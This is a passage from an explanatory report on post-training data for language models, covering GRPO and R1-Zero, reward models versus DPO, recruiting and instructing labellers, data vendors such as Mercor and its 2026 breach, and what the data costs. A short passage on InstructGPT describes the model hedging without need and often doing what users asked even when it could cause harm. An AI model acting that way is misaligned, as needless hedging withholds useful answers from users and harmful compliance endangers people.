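| Wrong format, no result found | −3.0 | −1.29 |

GRPO makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four had received the same reward, the differences would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds at least partly.

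R1-Zero made progress in mathematics, where DPO on a base model had stalled. Its base model was far larger than those in the budget experiment, and it learned from its own answers rather than a fixed dataset, so the reward could discourage bad one-word answers. The reward also covered format, so the policy could learn the format without demonstrations. The cold-start problem may therefore be much milder outside the small models and fixed datasets that Raghavendra and colleagues studied.

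R1-Zero had a different weakness in that it wrote poorly and sometimes switched between languages within an answer. Checking the final result doesn't penalise this, because the result can be correct even if no one can follow the reasoning. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a small set of worked solutions before the reinforcement learning. As Zeng and colleagues describe, DeepSeek also used supervised fine-tuning and preference data in the later stages to improve the model's language. The company could train a model to find correct answers without demonstrations, but it used them again to make the answers readable.

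### Do separate stages waste information?

In the standard recipe, the reward model never trains on the demonstrations, even though each one shows what a person considered a good answer. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) argues that this wastes information, especially when one dataset is much smaller than the other.

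They illustrate the problem with two answers, A and B, that are equally good. Of 100 demonstrations, 50 give A and 50 give B. Of ten comparisons, six happen to favour A. RLHF multiplies the odds from the two datasets:

(50/50) × (6/4) = 1.5

The resulting policy gives A 60% of the time, so the ten comparisons outweigh the 100 demonstrations. The joint method instead pools the counts and gives A with probability (50 + 6) / (100 + 10), or about 51%.

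The example is somewhat unfair to RLHF because it fixes the KL penalty. A developer with only ten comparisons could increase the penalty. Doubling it would reduce A's odds to the square root of 1.5 and its share to 55%. The example also assumes the aim is to reproduce how often people choose each answer, whereas developers usually want the policy to write better answers than the demonstrations.

In practice, Li and colleagues alternate between training the policy against the current reward model and training the reward model on human comparisons and on demonstrations paired with the policy's latest answers. This in effect combines ordinary RLHF with inverse reinforcement learning. They also tested two simpler versions that need no reward model. The direct version adds an SFT loss to DPO's loss, and the self-play version adds pairs like those used in SPIN.

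They tested all three on a one-billion-parameter model, using 10,000 demonstrations and either 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons. A separate, publicly available reward model scored the answers. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model with about 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons, and averaged its scores on six benchmarks.

| Method | 1B model, 5,000 comparisons | 1B model, 10,000 comparisons | 7B model, benchmark average (%) |
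|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.63 | 0.63 | 60.35 |
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 | 63.19 |
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 | not tested in the same way |
| Joint, direct version | 0.75 | 0.80 | 64.29 |
| Joint, self-play version | 0.64 | 0.67 | 64.50 |
| Joint, full method | 1.17 | 1.19 | 64.75 |

On the small model, the joint method with 5,000 comparisons scored higher than RLHF with 10,000. But its "demonstrations" were preferred answers the researchers selected from Anthropic's comparison data, so the experiment didn't test combining human writing with human judgement. The joint method's reward model also kept training on the policy's latest answers, so some of the improvement may have come from this fresh data rather than the demonstrations.

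The improvement over DPO on the larger model was only 1.6 points, and more than half of it came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The direct version worked best with the smallest of the three weights tried on the demonstration loss, 0.0001, which makes it harder to credit the demonstrations with the gain. The joint reward model scored 72.6% on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, against 71.2% for an ordinary one. Nearly all of this difference came from reasoning questions, on which it scored 76.8% against 69.2%.

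A test with simulated robots gives stronger support for the joint method. Li and colleagues took their demonstrations from a skilled policy and their comparisons from weaker ones. In a task where a one-legged robot hops forwards, the demonstrations scored about 3,560 points on average, while the preferred behaviour in the comparisons scored about 3,020. RLHF started from a policy that imitated the demonstrations and failed to improve it, because its reward model was trained only on the weaker behaviour and could do little to guide a policy that was already better. The joint method started from a random policy and ended with a higher score than RLHF.

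Demonstrations can give a reward model examples of good performance when the comparisons contain only mediocre ones. Language model developers more often have policies that already match the demonstrations, so they need new comparisons instead.

### Why a reward model can help without adding information

How a developer uses a set of comparisons matters, even when all the information comes from that set. A reward model seems unnecessary, since DPO can train the policy on the comparisons directly. Swamy and colleagues point out that, by the data processing inequality, processing data can never add information about where the data came from. A reward model can therefore contain no more information than the comparisons do. The answers the policy writes during reinforcement learning add no human judgement either, because only the reward model scores them.

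A policy can itself serve as a reward model, with the log probability of an answer as its score. Swamy and colleagues prove that if ordinary reward models can express exactly the same scores as policies, and training always finds the best solution, then training a policy directly on preference data produces the same policy as training a reward model first and optimizing against it. With a reference model, they prove a similar result for DPO under the further assumption that the policy can represent the ideal solution. Under these conditions, a separate reward model should not improve the policy.

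In practice, using a reward model usually helps. Zeng and colleagues cite a comparison on Anthropic's early preference data in which GPT-4 preferred the PPO-trained model's answers 42% of the time and the DPO-trained model's 30%, with the rest tied. But the two models also differed in training algorithm, so the reward model may not explain the whole gap.

Swamy and colleagues used DPO throughout to remove this difference. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one policy directly on the human comparisons. For another, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries for each post, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on those pairs. With GPT-4o as the judge, this policy wrote better summaries. Its win rate stayed 10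 to 12 points higher even when they used much smaller parts of the dataset. The same procedure also improved a policy that had already been trained with DPO on the human comparisons.

They then tested several possible explanations:

- **More training.** The gap remained when they gave ordinary DPO a second pass through the data.
- **More answers to learn from.** Adding prompts nearly tripled the number of pairs scored by the reward model but hardly changed the result.
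- **More varied comparisons.** The reward model still helped when all the answers in its training data came from a single SFT model.

However, reward models predicted unseen comparisons better than policies used as reward models, even though both started from the same model and trained on the same data. Swamy and colleagues think this is because judging is often simpler to learn than producing. In their example of a maze, a model can judge routes once it learns that a good one reaches the exit without passing through walls, but to produce a route it needs to know which way to turn at every point, which takes far more comparisons to learn. On this account, the reward model learns the simple rule from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then uses computation to find a policy that follows it.

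If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as producing. The researchers created two such cases. In one, the models wrote two-word summaries, and the reward model improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. In the other, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's summary. Judging by this score requires the reference summary, and any model that had the reference could copy it. The reward model brought no improvement in this case, although a second pass of ordinary DPO still helped slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

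These tests are persuasive because the prediction could easily have failed. But they cover only summarising with small models, GPT-4o provided most of the judgements, and nobody directly measured how complex the two rules were. Two-word summaries may also leave less room for improvement of any kind. If the explanation is right, the advantage would disappear with unlimited comparisons, and a reward model would be a way to get more out of a limited dataset.

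### What each job requires

Training by feedback requires a policy that sometimes writes an acceptable answer, but the policy doesn't have to learn to do this from demonstrations, as Anthropic's early assistant and R1-Zero show.

Demonstrations are still an efficient way to show a model the desired behaviour, because they spare labellers from sorting through failed attempts. This is why the first few hundred demonstrations can help much more than the next ten thousand.

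A developer who only wants the policy to write as well as the people or models that wrote the demonstrations doesn't need preference judgements. For the policy to surpass them reliably, the developer needs evidence about which of the policy's own answers are better. A program can provide this evidence when the task has a checkable result. For open-ended requests, a person or model has to compare the answers, and no number of demonstrations can replace those comparisons.

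## Recruiting, instructing and checking the people who produce the data

A developer can hire people directly to write demonstrations and judge comparisons, or buy their work from a vendor that recruits and manages them. Either way, someone screens the candidates, writes instructions explaining what a good answer looks like, and runs a trial. Collection then proceeds in batches, and the developer uses what it finds in each batch to correct the next.

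Both kinds of data go through these steps, but the work differs at each one:

| Step | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Find people | Good writers who know the subject | People who know the subject well enough to spot errors |
| Screen them | Read samples of their writing | See how often their choices match the researchers' |
| Instruct them | Describe a good answer | Say which quality wins when two conflict |
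| Run a trial | Needs only prompts | Needs prompts and a working model |
| Collect | Any time before training | While the model that wrote the answers is still current |
| Check | Read the answers | Have several people judge the same pair |
| Feed back | Edit or replace weak answers | Retrain, test the policy and show labellers the new version |

A reviewer can read a bad demonstration, see what is wrong with it and fix it. A comparison is a single choice that doesn't show how carefully the person made it, so developers mostly have to check comparisons by counting how often people agree.

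The same people often write demonstrations and judge model output. Horgan's *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026) describes a recruiting email that Mercor, a vendor that supplies experts to AI companies, sent to a science writer in November 2026. The email offered work for "generalists" who write prompts and reference answers and also grade model output.

### InstructGPT's 40 contractors

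OpenAI found its contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. Some prompts dealt with controversial subjects, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at noticing harmful output. The screening test measured how well candidates handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task.

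A short test of agreement can do little more than rule out careless candidates. Suppose a candidate agrees with the researchers on 73% of pairs in the long run. On a test of 50 pairs, the candidate's score would vary by chance, falling between about 60% and 86% in 19 cases out of 20. A test of 400 pairs would narrow that range to between 69% and 77%, but it would take eight times as long.

It's hard to say how much the screening achieved. The second group of labellers came from the same two sources and took no test, yet they agreed with one another about as often as the screened group did and judged InstructGPT similarly. But neither result measures how well they would have recognised harmful content, which was much of the reason for the test.

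Ouyang and colleagues kept their team of contractors small so that they could talk to people who did the work full time. They trained the contractors at the start, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room, where everyone could see how to handle an odd case. To save money, they had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each. They acknowledged that more labels per comparison would have helped identify subjects on which the contractors disagreed, where one model is unlikely to suit everybody.

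According to the paper, most of the labellers were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and more than 96% of the data was in English. They were paid to work under somebody else's instructions. They hadn't written the customers' prompts and couldn't see where an answer would be used, so their choices were partly guesses about what the customers wanted.

Hiring a more representative team of labelers would have changed only some of the influences on the data. The researchers' preferences also shaped it, because they wrote the instructions and decided difficult cases. Customers' interests shaped it too, because customers supplied most of the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI chose these customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards people those employees knew.

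### What the instructions decide

Companies rarely publish their labelling instructions. OpenAI published those for InstructGPT but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy and put it back online. Without the instructions, outsiders can't tell whether a model's behaviour comes from what its labellers were told to reward, the labellers' own tastes or a problem in training.

InstructGPT suggests that a single instruction to labellers can change how a model behaves. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the trained model sometimes hedged unnecessarily. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that the result was hard to predict because too many factors were involved. The researchers suspect that labellers applied the instruction too broadly and that the reward model learned to favour hedging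 as a result. They didn't test this by changing the instruction and collecting the data again.

Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labellers to mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but labellers had to speculate about how someone might eventually use it. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content, denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant.

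Labellers comparing answers also need a rule for when qualities conflict. If a user asks for something dangerous, one answer may be more helpful and the other safer. During training, InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers ultimately cared more about those. The same pair of answers could therefore get opposite labels at the two stages, even if no labeller made a mistake. A developer who pools old and new comparisons has to know which rule applied to each. The training rule may also help explain why the models usually did what the user asked even when it could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues called perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

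Demonstrations avoid some of this trouble because a labeller can choose only from the answers on the screen, while a writer can resolve the conflict in the text, for example by refusing the dangerous part of a request and helping with the rest.

The labelling interface can affect which answer people choose. Lambert says that designing these interfaces is more art than science, because few people have studied how small changes affect judgements. For example, users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly. If labellers can see that one of two models is faster, some of their preferences may reflect the delay rather than the answer.

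### Six weeks with a vendor

Most of what outsiders know about buying preference data comes from Lambert, who has done it at two organisations. The first difficulty is getting a vendor's attention, because vendors have a limited supply of good workers and favour customers with large budgets or famous names. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer, but a newcomer may still struggle to get data quickly. The standard contract may also forbid the buyer from releasing the data publicly, which matters to developers of open models.

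Buyer and vendor then agree on the instructions and a schedule. The buyer has to book work in high demand, such as mathematics or programming, weeks ahead. If the buyer's model isn't ready in time, the vendor may be unable to move the date because it has promised the same people to other customers.

A typical small contract for preference data runs for six weeks, with a delivery each week. The buyer uses the first deliveries to find gaps in its instructions and expects to discard much of that data. It hopes to see the new comparisons improving the model by week four or five. If it discards the first two deliveries, it has four left, and only one or two of those are still to come when it learns whether the data helps.

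In the week between deliveries, the team may have to check the batch, retrain the reward model, run reinforcement learning, test the new policy and put it online for the labellers. Reinforcement learning alone can take more than a day. If any step fails, the labellers spend another week comparing answers from the old policy. Lambert therefore advises having the whole training and evaluation system in place before the first delivery.

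Buying demonstrations involves much less time pressure than buying preference data, because the writers don't need access to the model and nothing they write depends on its current version. If the training code breaks, the demonstrations can wait until someone repairs it.

### Hugging Face's first attempt

*Futures of the data foundry business model*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes the first time Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, bought preference data for models it was training. Lambert worked there at the time. The contract ran for the usual six weeks, and the comparisons used answers from Hugging Face's own models, as the standard advice recommends. But the team wasn't ready to use the data well and saw no meaningful improvement in its evaluations. In the final weeks, it had to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it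 had little confidence in.

Lambert blames the team's lack of preparation. The account contains no figures and no test of the same data in a better training system, so the comparisons may have been poor too. It does show how a buyer can follow the advice about on-policy data and still gain little if the team can't use the comparisons to improve the policy while they are fresh.

Hugging Face also commissioned No Robots, a set of human-written demonstrations that it released in 2023. The company didn't need a good policy to commission them.

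### How bad data shows itself

Ambiguous instructions tend to produce disagreement on particular kinds of prompt. If some labellers take "helpful" to mean thorough and others brief, they will disagree about long answers and agree about most other things. The developer then has to decide what it wants, rewrite the instruction and have those pairs labelled again. When only one person labels each pair, as in most of InstructGPT's data, the data don't show the disagreement.

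A reviewer can see the same problem in demonstrations by reading a few answers side by side, because some writers will have produced a paragraph and others a page.

Labellers' standards can also drift while the instructions stay the same. Lambert lists changes in preferences during labelling as one reason people's choices don't fit a single fixed scale. One likely cause is that labellers get used to better answers and become harder to please. A developer can look for drift by mixing in old pairs that researchers have already judged and tracking how often labellers agree with them. This check detects drift across a whole team much more easily than drift in one person. Suppose agreement falls from 75% to 65% over a month. If one person judges 50 such pairs each time, the drop could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about nine points. If 40 people each judge 50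 different pairs, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and the drop is far too large to be chance.

Some vendors have tried to build common standards in person. Lambert's article recounts a report that Scale AI flew dozens of contractors to Texas and Florida for several days of rating answers and writing essays. About 50 of them worked on Google's chatbot Bard in Austin, where they reviewed each other's responses. Meeting in person gives writers feedback that an agreement score can't, though few buyers could arrange it for thousands of people.

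Workers may also let a chatbot do the job. Lambert warned in 2024 that it was getting harder to guarantee that a vendor's data didn't come partly or entirely from a language model. A reviewer of demonstrations might notice that several writers share the same phrasing and structure, or that long answers arrive faster than anyone could type them. These signs are weak, because a good writer may sound like a chatbot and a cheat can edit the text. A labeller who pastes two answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict leaves even less evidence. Several labellers who consult the same chatbot will usually agree, which might even make the data look better. NVIDIA asked for a written reason with each judgement for HelpSteer3, but this doesn't rule out cheating, because a chatbot can write the reason too.

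According to Lambert, some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. A delay in delivering demonstrations or comparisons postpones the training run. It can also make comparisons less useful, because the policy may have changed before they arrive.

The usual accuracy test can miss this last problem. The reward model may do well on a held-out part of the late batch because that part and the rest contain answers from the same old policy. To check whether the reward model still works on the current policy's answers, the developer needs new judgements of them.

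### Working for a vendor in 2026

The people who produce the data see little of the project. A 2026 feature by Josh Dzieza for The Verge and New York Magazine, recommended by Longreads, draws on interviews with dozens of workers at Mercor and similar companies. One of them, whom Dzieza calls Katya, had lost work in content marketing to AI. Her story also appears in 凤凰网's Chinese translation of the feature, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

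An AI interviewer named Melvin questioned Katya about her CV. Her job offer required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing questions users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Managers called the customer only "the client" and didn't explain what the project was for.

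The project stopped two days after Katya started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Mercor soon offered her another job, judging how well a chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was right in conversations with real users. The offer came on a Sunday evening, and the introductory video call was set for 45 minutes after she was to sign the contract. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

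Nobody told Katya why the first project ended. A buyer that finds a fault in its instructions or sees no improvement has good reason to stop collecting data suddenly. When the workers are contractors with no guaranteed hours, they bear much of the cost.

Such conditions can also damage the data. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unpaid training, waits for work, sudden loss of access, unclear evaluation criteria and time pressure among the problems US data workers face. A union has a reason to collect complaints, so the list doesn't show how common each problem is. But a person who is short of time and unsure how the company measures good work will be tempted to judge by length and polish. OpenAI's contractors could at least ask the researchers who would use the data. Mercor had about 30,000 people working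 each week, by its own figure in Dzieza's feature, which is too many for a buyer to talk to in one chat room.

### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026 attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The altered versions stole login details from systems that installed them, and Mercor was among thousands of companies affected. Mercor told workers in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and had downloaded personal information.

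TechCrunch first reported that Mercor had confirmed the incident (Smalley, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of the company's data. Fortune (2026) mentioned unconfirmed reports that the stolen material included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Such a leak could hurt a developer even if it included no personal information, because the developer's prompts and grading criteria reveal what it wants its next model to do better.

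Meta paused its work with Mercor, as Wired first reported and a Meta spokesman confirmed to the Wall Street Journal. In the Journal article, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, Bindley (2026) counted at least seven class-action lawsuits. They alleged that the breach had exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. One suit accused Mercor of violating federal rules by sharing the results of background checks with its partners. Mercor strongly disputed the claims, calling them speculative.

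If the allegation about screenshots is right, monitoring that could help catch workers who use chatbots also created a collection of private data that someone could steal.

Mercor (2026) announced in June that, according to its investigation, the breach had affected sensitive information for only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million registered experts. It said the effect on customers was also very limited because many of them run the work on their own platforms, and that all frontier labs had increased their work with it. The claim about frontier labs can be true only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as one. Meta had paused its work with Mercor and, by then or soon afterwards, ended it permanently after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*.

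Mercor kept growing after losing Meta. In *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, Dina (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers and reported early talks with investors at twice the previous valuation. Another vendor, Sama, which once worked for both Meta and OpenAI, told creditors that it was liquidating and cited lawsuits, as Perrigo reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026).

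A developer can reduce its dependence on vendors by employing annotators itself. Google was already doing this in 2024, when Lambert wrote that he expected more companies to follow for reasons of cost and control. The prompts and instructions then stay within the company, and researchers can talk to the annotators. But the company has to recruit experts in every subject it wants to cover and find other work for them in weeks when no policy is ready for comparison.

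## What the data costs

Most of the money pays for people's time, whether a developer employs annotators or goes through a vendor. Published prices vary widely. Raghavendra and colleagues used prices from Kiela and colleagues, who put a simple written example at $0.50 to $1.00 in 2021, and from Lee and colleagues, who reported in 2024 paying Google Cloud's annotation service $0.67 per comparison. By October 2026, recruiters were offering attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

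### Why the prices differ

The difference exists partly because Kiela and colleagues were pricing short examples for testing language models, which take far less work than a full answer from an assistant. At $30 an hour, $0.67 pays for 80 seconds, which is long enough to choose between two short summaries but not to check a program or a legal argument.

Hourly pay varies too. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, reports that the platform run by the vendor Surge AI paid around $30 an hour (*Feeding the machine* also mentions a lawsuit over unpaid wages there). Katya, the content marketer who ended up at Mercor, first saw the work advertised at $45 an hour and up, according to 凤凰网. The other rates here come from the recruiters' offers that PYMNTS lists:

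| Worker | Pay per hour | Pay for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator on Surge AI's platform | about $30 | $5 |
| Copywriter recruited for Mercor | from $45 | from $7.50 |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | up to $20 |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | $28 |
| Attorney | up to $400 | up to $67 |

Most of these are advertised rates, and average earnings may be lower, especially for people who spend unpaid hours waiting for tasks.

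The buyer pays more than the worker receives. Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue on to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of leaked financial documents. The buyer also discards some of what it receives. Together these give a rough formula:

price per usable record = (hourly pay × hours per record) / (workers' share of the price × share of records kept)

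Suppose a comparison takes ten minutes, the workers get two thirds of the price, and the buyer keeps four of six equal weekly batches. If the workers earn $30 an hour, each usable comparison costs $5 / (⅔ × ⅔), or $11.25. If they earn $400 an hour, it costs $150, about 13 times as much, without anyone overcharging.

Real contracts seem to fall within this range. Lambert puts a small six-week contract for preference data at about $500,000. In a July 2023 podcast episode titled *Llama 2*, he estimated that Meta's model had cost $20 million to $25 million, most of it for preference data. Spread over the 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected, the total comes to $14 to $18 each. At those prices, the small contract would buy roughly 28,000 to 35,000 comparisons.

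Meta never confirmed the estimate. Lambert had scaled up the price of Hugging Face's pilot contract, so the $14 to $18 mainly reflects what Hugging Face was paying. Still, that range is more than 20 times Lee and colleagues' price, and Lambert's explanation fits the formula. Every extra question, such as a separate judgement of safety, makes the task slower. A conversation of several turns also takes longer than a single prompt, and the vendors had few people who knew much about code.

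Some records now cost far more than any of these. In November 2026 the Chinese business site Huxiu reported asking prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $450) for one record of how a user behaved in an app, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a complete recording of someone doing a task. Such a recording resembles a demonstration, but it may cover hours of activity across several programs. The figures come from people in the industry, and buyers may pay less than the asking price. Huxiu also reports that some model developers have begun to train with and without a purchased dataset to see whether it was worth the money, and that they blacklist suppliers of messy data.

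### A budget for InstructGPT's two datasets

OpenAI hasn't published what it paid for InstructGPT's data, but we can make a rough estimate from the sizes of the datasets. The estimate below assumes that a demonstration takes 20 minutes to write, a ranking takes 10 minutes, everyone earns $30 an hour, and the team collects three further rounds of comparisons as the policy changes. The extra rounds are hypothetical, since OpenAI mostly used answers from its SFT models.

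| Work | Records | Hours | Cost at $30 an hour | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 13,000 | 4,333 | $130,000 | $650,000 |
| First round of rankings | 33,000 | 5,500 | $165,000 | $825,000 |
| Three more rounds | 99,000 | 16,500 | $495,000 | $2,475,000 |
| Total | 145,000 | 26,333 | $790,000 | $3,950,000 |

In the first round, demonstrations and rankings cost similar amounts, $295,000 together. A team of 40 working full time could do this work in about six weeks. If the team then repeats the comparisons, the extra rounds make up 63% of the total cost, and all comparisons, including the first-round rankings, make up 84%. Paying expert rates multiplies every cost by five, so these shares stay the same.

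The gap widens if the developer moves to a new base model, reusing the demonstrations but repeating all four rounds of comparisons. At $30 an hour, the data for both models then costs $1.45 million, of which demonstrations account for 9%.

For InstructGPT, the assumed times probably understate the comparisons' share of the cost. Twenty minutes is probably too long for writing a demonstration, because many of the written answers were very short, and ten minutes may be too short for ranking nine answers. The demonstrations would cost as much as the three extra rounds only if each demonstration took 76 minutes.

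Some records in 2026 do take three hours to write, like the tasks in Katya's first project at Mercor. At $45 an hour, each one costs $135 in wages, and 13,000 would cost $1.76 million, well above the $660,000 for four rounds of rankings by generalists. A developer buying such records would spend most of its money on writing, at least until it reused them. It would also have little reason to buy 13,000, because models now write ordinary demonstrations well.

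Costs also depend on what each group is paid. If specialists write the demonstrations at $150 an hour and generalists do all the ranking at $30 an hour, the demonstrations cost $650,000 and the rankings cost $660,000. Saving money by having generalists rank the answers makes sense for tone or clarity, but not for technical content.

The budget covers wages for one judgement per prompt, which is mostly what Ouyang and colleagues collected. Three judgements per prompt would raise the cost of the rankings from $660,000 to $1.98 million. Using a vendor that pays its workers two thirds of its revenue would add half to any of these totals, raising the basic budget from $790,000 to about $1.2 million. The budget doesn't include screening, review, discarded batches or the researchers' time. Lambert thinks millions of dollars are probably spent on preference data that never contributes to a final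 model.

Ranking several answers to one prompt is cheaper than comparing each pair separately, because the labeler reads the prompt only once. At $30 an hour, a ten-minute ranking costs $5 in wages. Ranking four answers yields six pairs at $0.83 each, and ranking nine yields 36 pairs at $0.14 each. The saving is smaller than these prices suggest because the pairs contain overlapping information.

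### Labour and compute

Ouyang and colleagues report the total computation for the largest models in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. If a rented chip sustains 0.4 petaflop/s and costs $2 an hour, which is roughly right for recent hardware, one petaflop/s-day takes 60 chip-hours and costs $120.

| Training run | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining | Cost at $120 each |
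|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% | $437,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% | $590 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% | $7,200 |

By this estimate, the first $295,000 of human work cost nearly 40 times as much as the computation that used it. OpenAI paid more for computation on the hardware of the time. At five times the price, the labour would still have cost far more than the two fine-tuning runs ($39,000), but far less than pretraining (about $2.2 million). This agrees with Ouyang and colleagues, who state that the data and all the training runs for InstructGPT, including experimental ones, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. They concluded that OpenAI's customers would gain more from further spending on alignment than from a larger model.

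Labour costs outweigh compute costs even more clearly in small projects. Raghavendra and colleagues kept their models small so that fine-tuning would cost little enough, compared with annotation, to ignore. Compute makes up a larger share of the cost as the model grows, because each answer takes more computation to generate and to learn from, while a person needs no more time to judge an answer of the same length.

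Reinforcement learning has also become a bigger part of training. According to Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, used about $500,000 of compute for it. That is about 70 times the $7,200 calculated for InstructGPT. One industry estimate puts the post-training compute of Alibaba's Qwen team at around 5% of its pretraining compute, nearly three times InstructGPT's share. The same estimate describes most Chinese developers as at an early stage of scaling up reinforcement learning, so the share is probably higher at the leading American companies.

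Much of this extra computation goes into tasks with verifiable rewards. Once someone has written a mathematics problem and its answer, a model can attempt it thousands of times without further human work. A longer RLHF run, by contrast, requires new human comparisons.

By 2026, either the data or the post-training compute can cost more. Suppose pretraining costs $100 million and post-training uses 5% as much compute, or $5 million. Four rounds of rankings and a set of demonstrations at $150 an hour would cost $3.95 million in wages, or about $5.9 million through a vendor. At $30 an hour, the vendor's bill would be $1.2 million.

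### Mercor's revenue and the Chinese laboratories' spending

Developers rarely publish what they pay for data, so estimates of total spending mostly start from vendors' revenues. The best-documented recent figures are for the vendor Mercor. Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, reported from the company's financial documents that its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026. This was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year. About 91% of the 2026 revenue, or $559 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

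"Gross" means the total includes the contractors' pay. With two thirds going to them, Mercor would have kept about $205 million to cover everything else. Reportedly, revenue was running at $2 billion a year by June, and Mercor told investors to expect $2.8 billion by the end of 2026. These are annualised rates, which multiply a recent month by twelve, not money already received.

The $559 million covers more than demonstrations and comparisons. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company also sells evaluations, which measure a model without necessarily training it, and environments, in which agents practise using copies of workplace software. Deeptune, which Mercor bought in 2026, had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. Other vendors build imitations of Salesforce and Excel,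 according to The Information, a business news site.

An environment takes skilled human work to build, but the product is neither an answer to imitate nor a judgement between two answers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) describes an example from Mercor that used 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists to train a large Qwen model. The model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16% to 27%. These products can also overlap. The list of criteria Katya wrote for each ideal answer could be used to grade a model in an evaluation or to reward it in training.

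Outsiders also can't easily add up what one developer spends. The Information reports that teams, and even individual researchers, often sign their own contracts with data start-ups, worth from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Anthropic has tried many vendors, while OpenAI manages its suppliers through a central team.

The six largest Chinese laboratories together supposedly spend $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. This commonly cited figure comes from a Forbes report of 5 August 2026. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs in the data-labelling business, who based it on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure is therefore third-hand and came through people who sell to that market. EconoTimes notes that it covers data-labelling services broadly, with no separate amount for environments.

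Mercor's accounts allow a rough check of the $500 million estimate. Roko's Basilisk puts Chinese customers at about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If Mercor's revenue that quarter was between $300 million and $400 million, those customers paid it $6 million to $8 million, or $24 million to $32 million a year. Other American vendors would have to account for the rest, about 95% of the $500 million. That is possible, since an investigation by the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine vendors to Chinese laboratories, but Mercor's accounts are weak evidence for the estimate.

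Even if the $500 million is right, it's small beside what Chinese companies spend on hardware. The research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed firms to invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). The payments to American vendors would equal 0.4% of that. This comparison overstates the gap, because the two groups of companies differ, the data centres also serve customers for years, and the $500 million leaves out Chinese vendors. The payments are larger relative to revenue, at nearly 5% of the annual recurring revenue of all Chinese AI models, which Rhodium puts at about $10.7 billion.

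### Does human data cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang argue that human data is the main marginal cost of training a frontier model, meaning the extra cost of the final run when the hardware and research already exist. They compared the total estimated 2024 revenues of major data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total reported compute costs of six leading models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. The revenues were about 3.1 times the compute costs.

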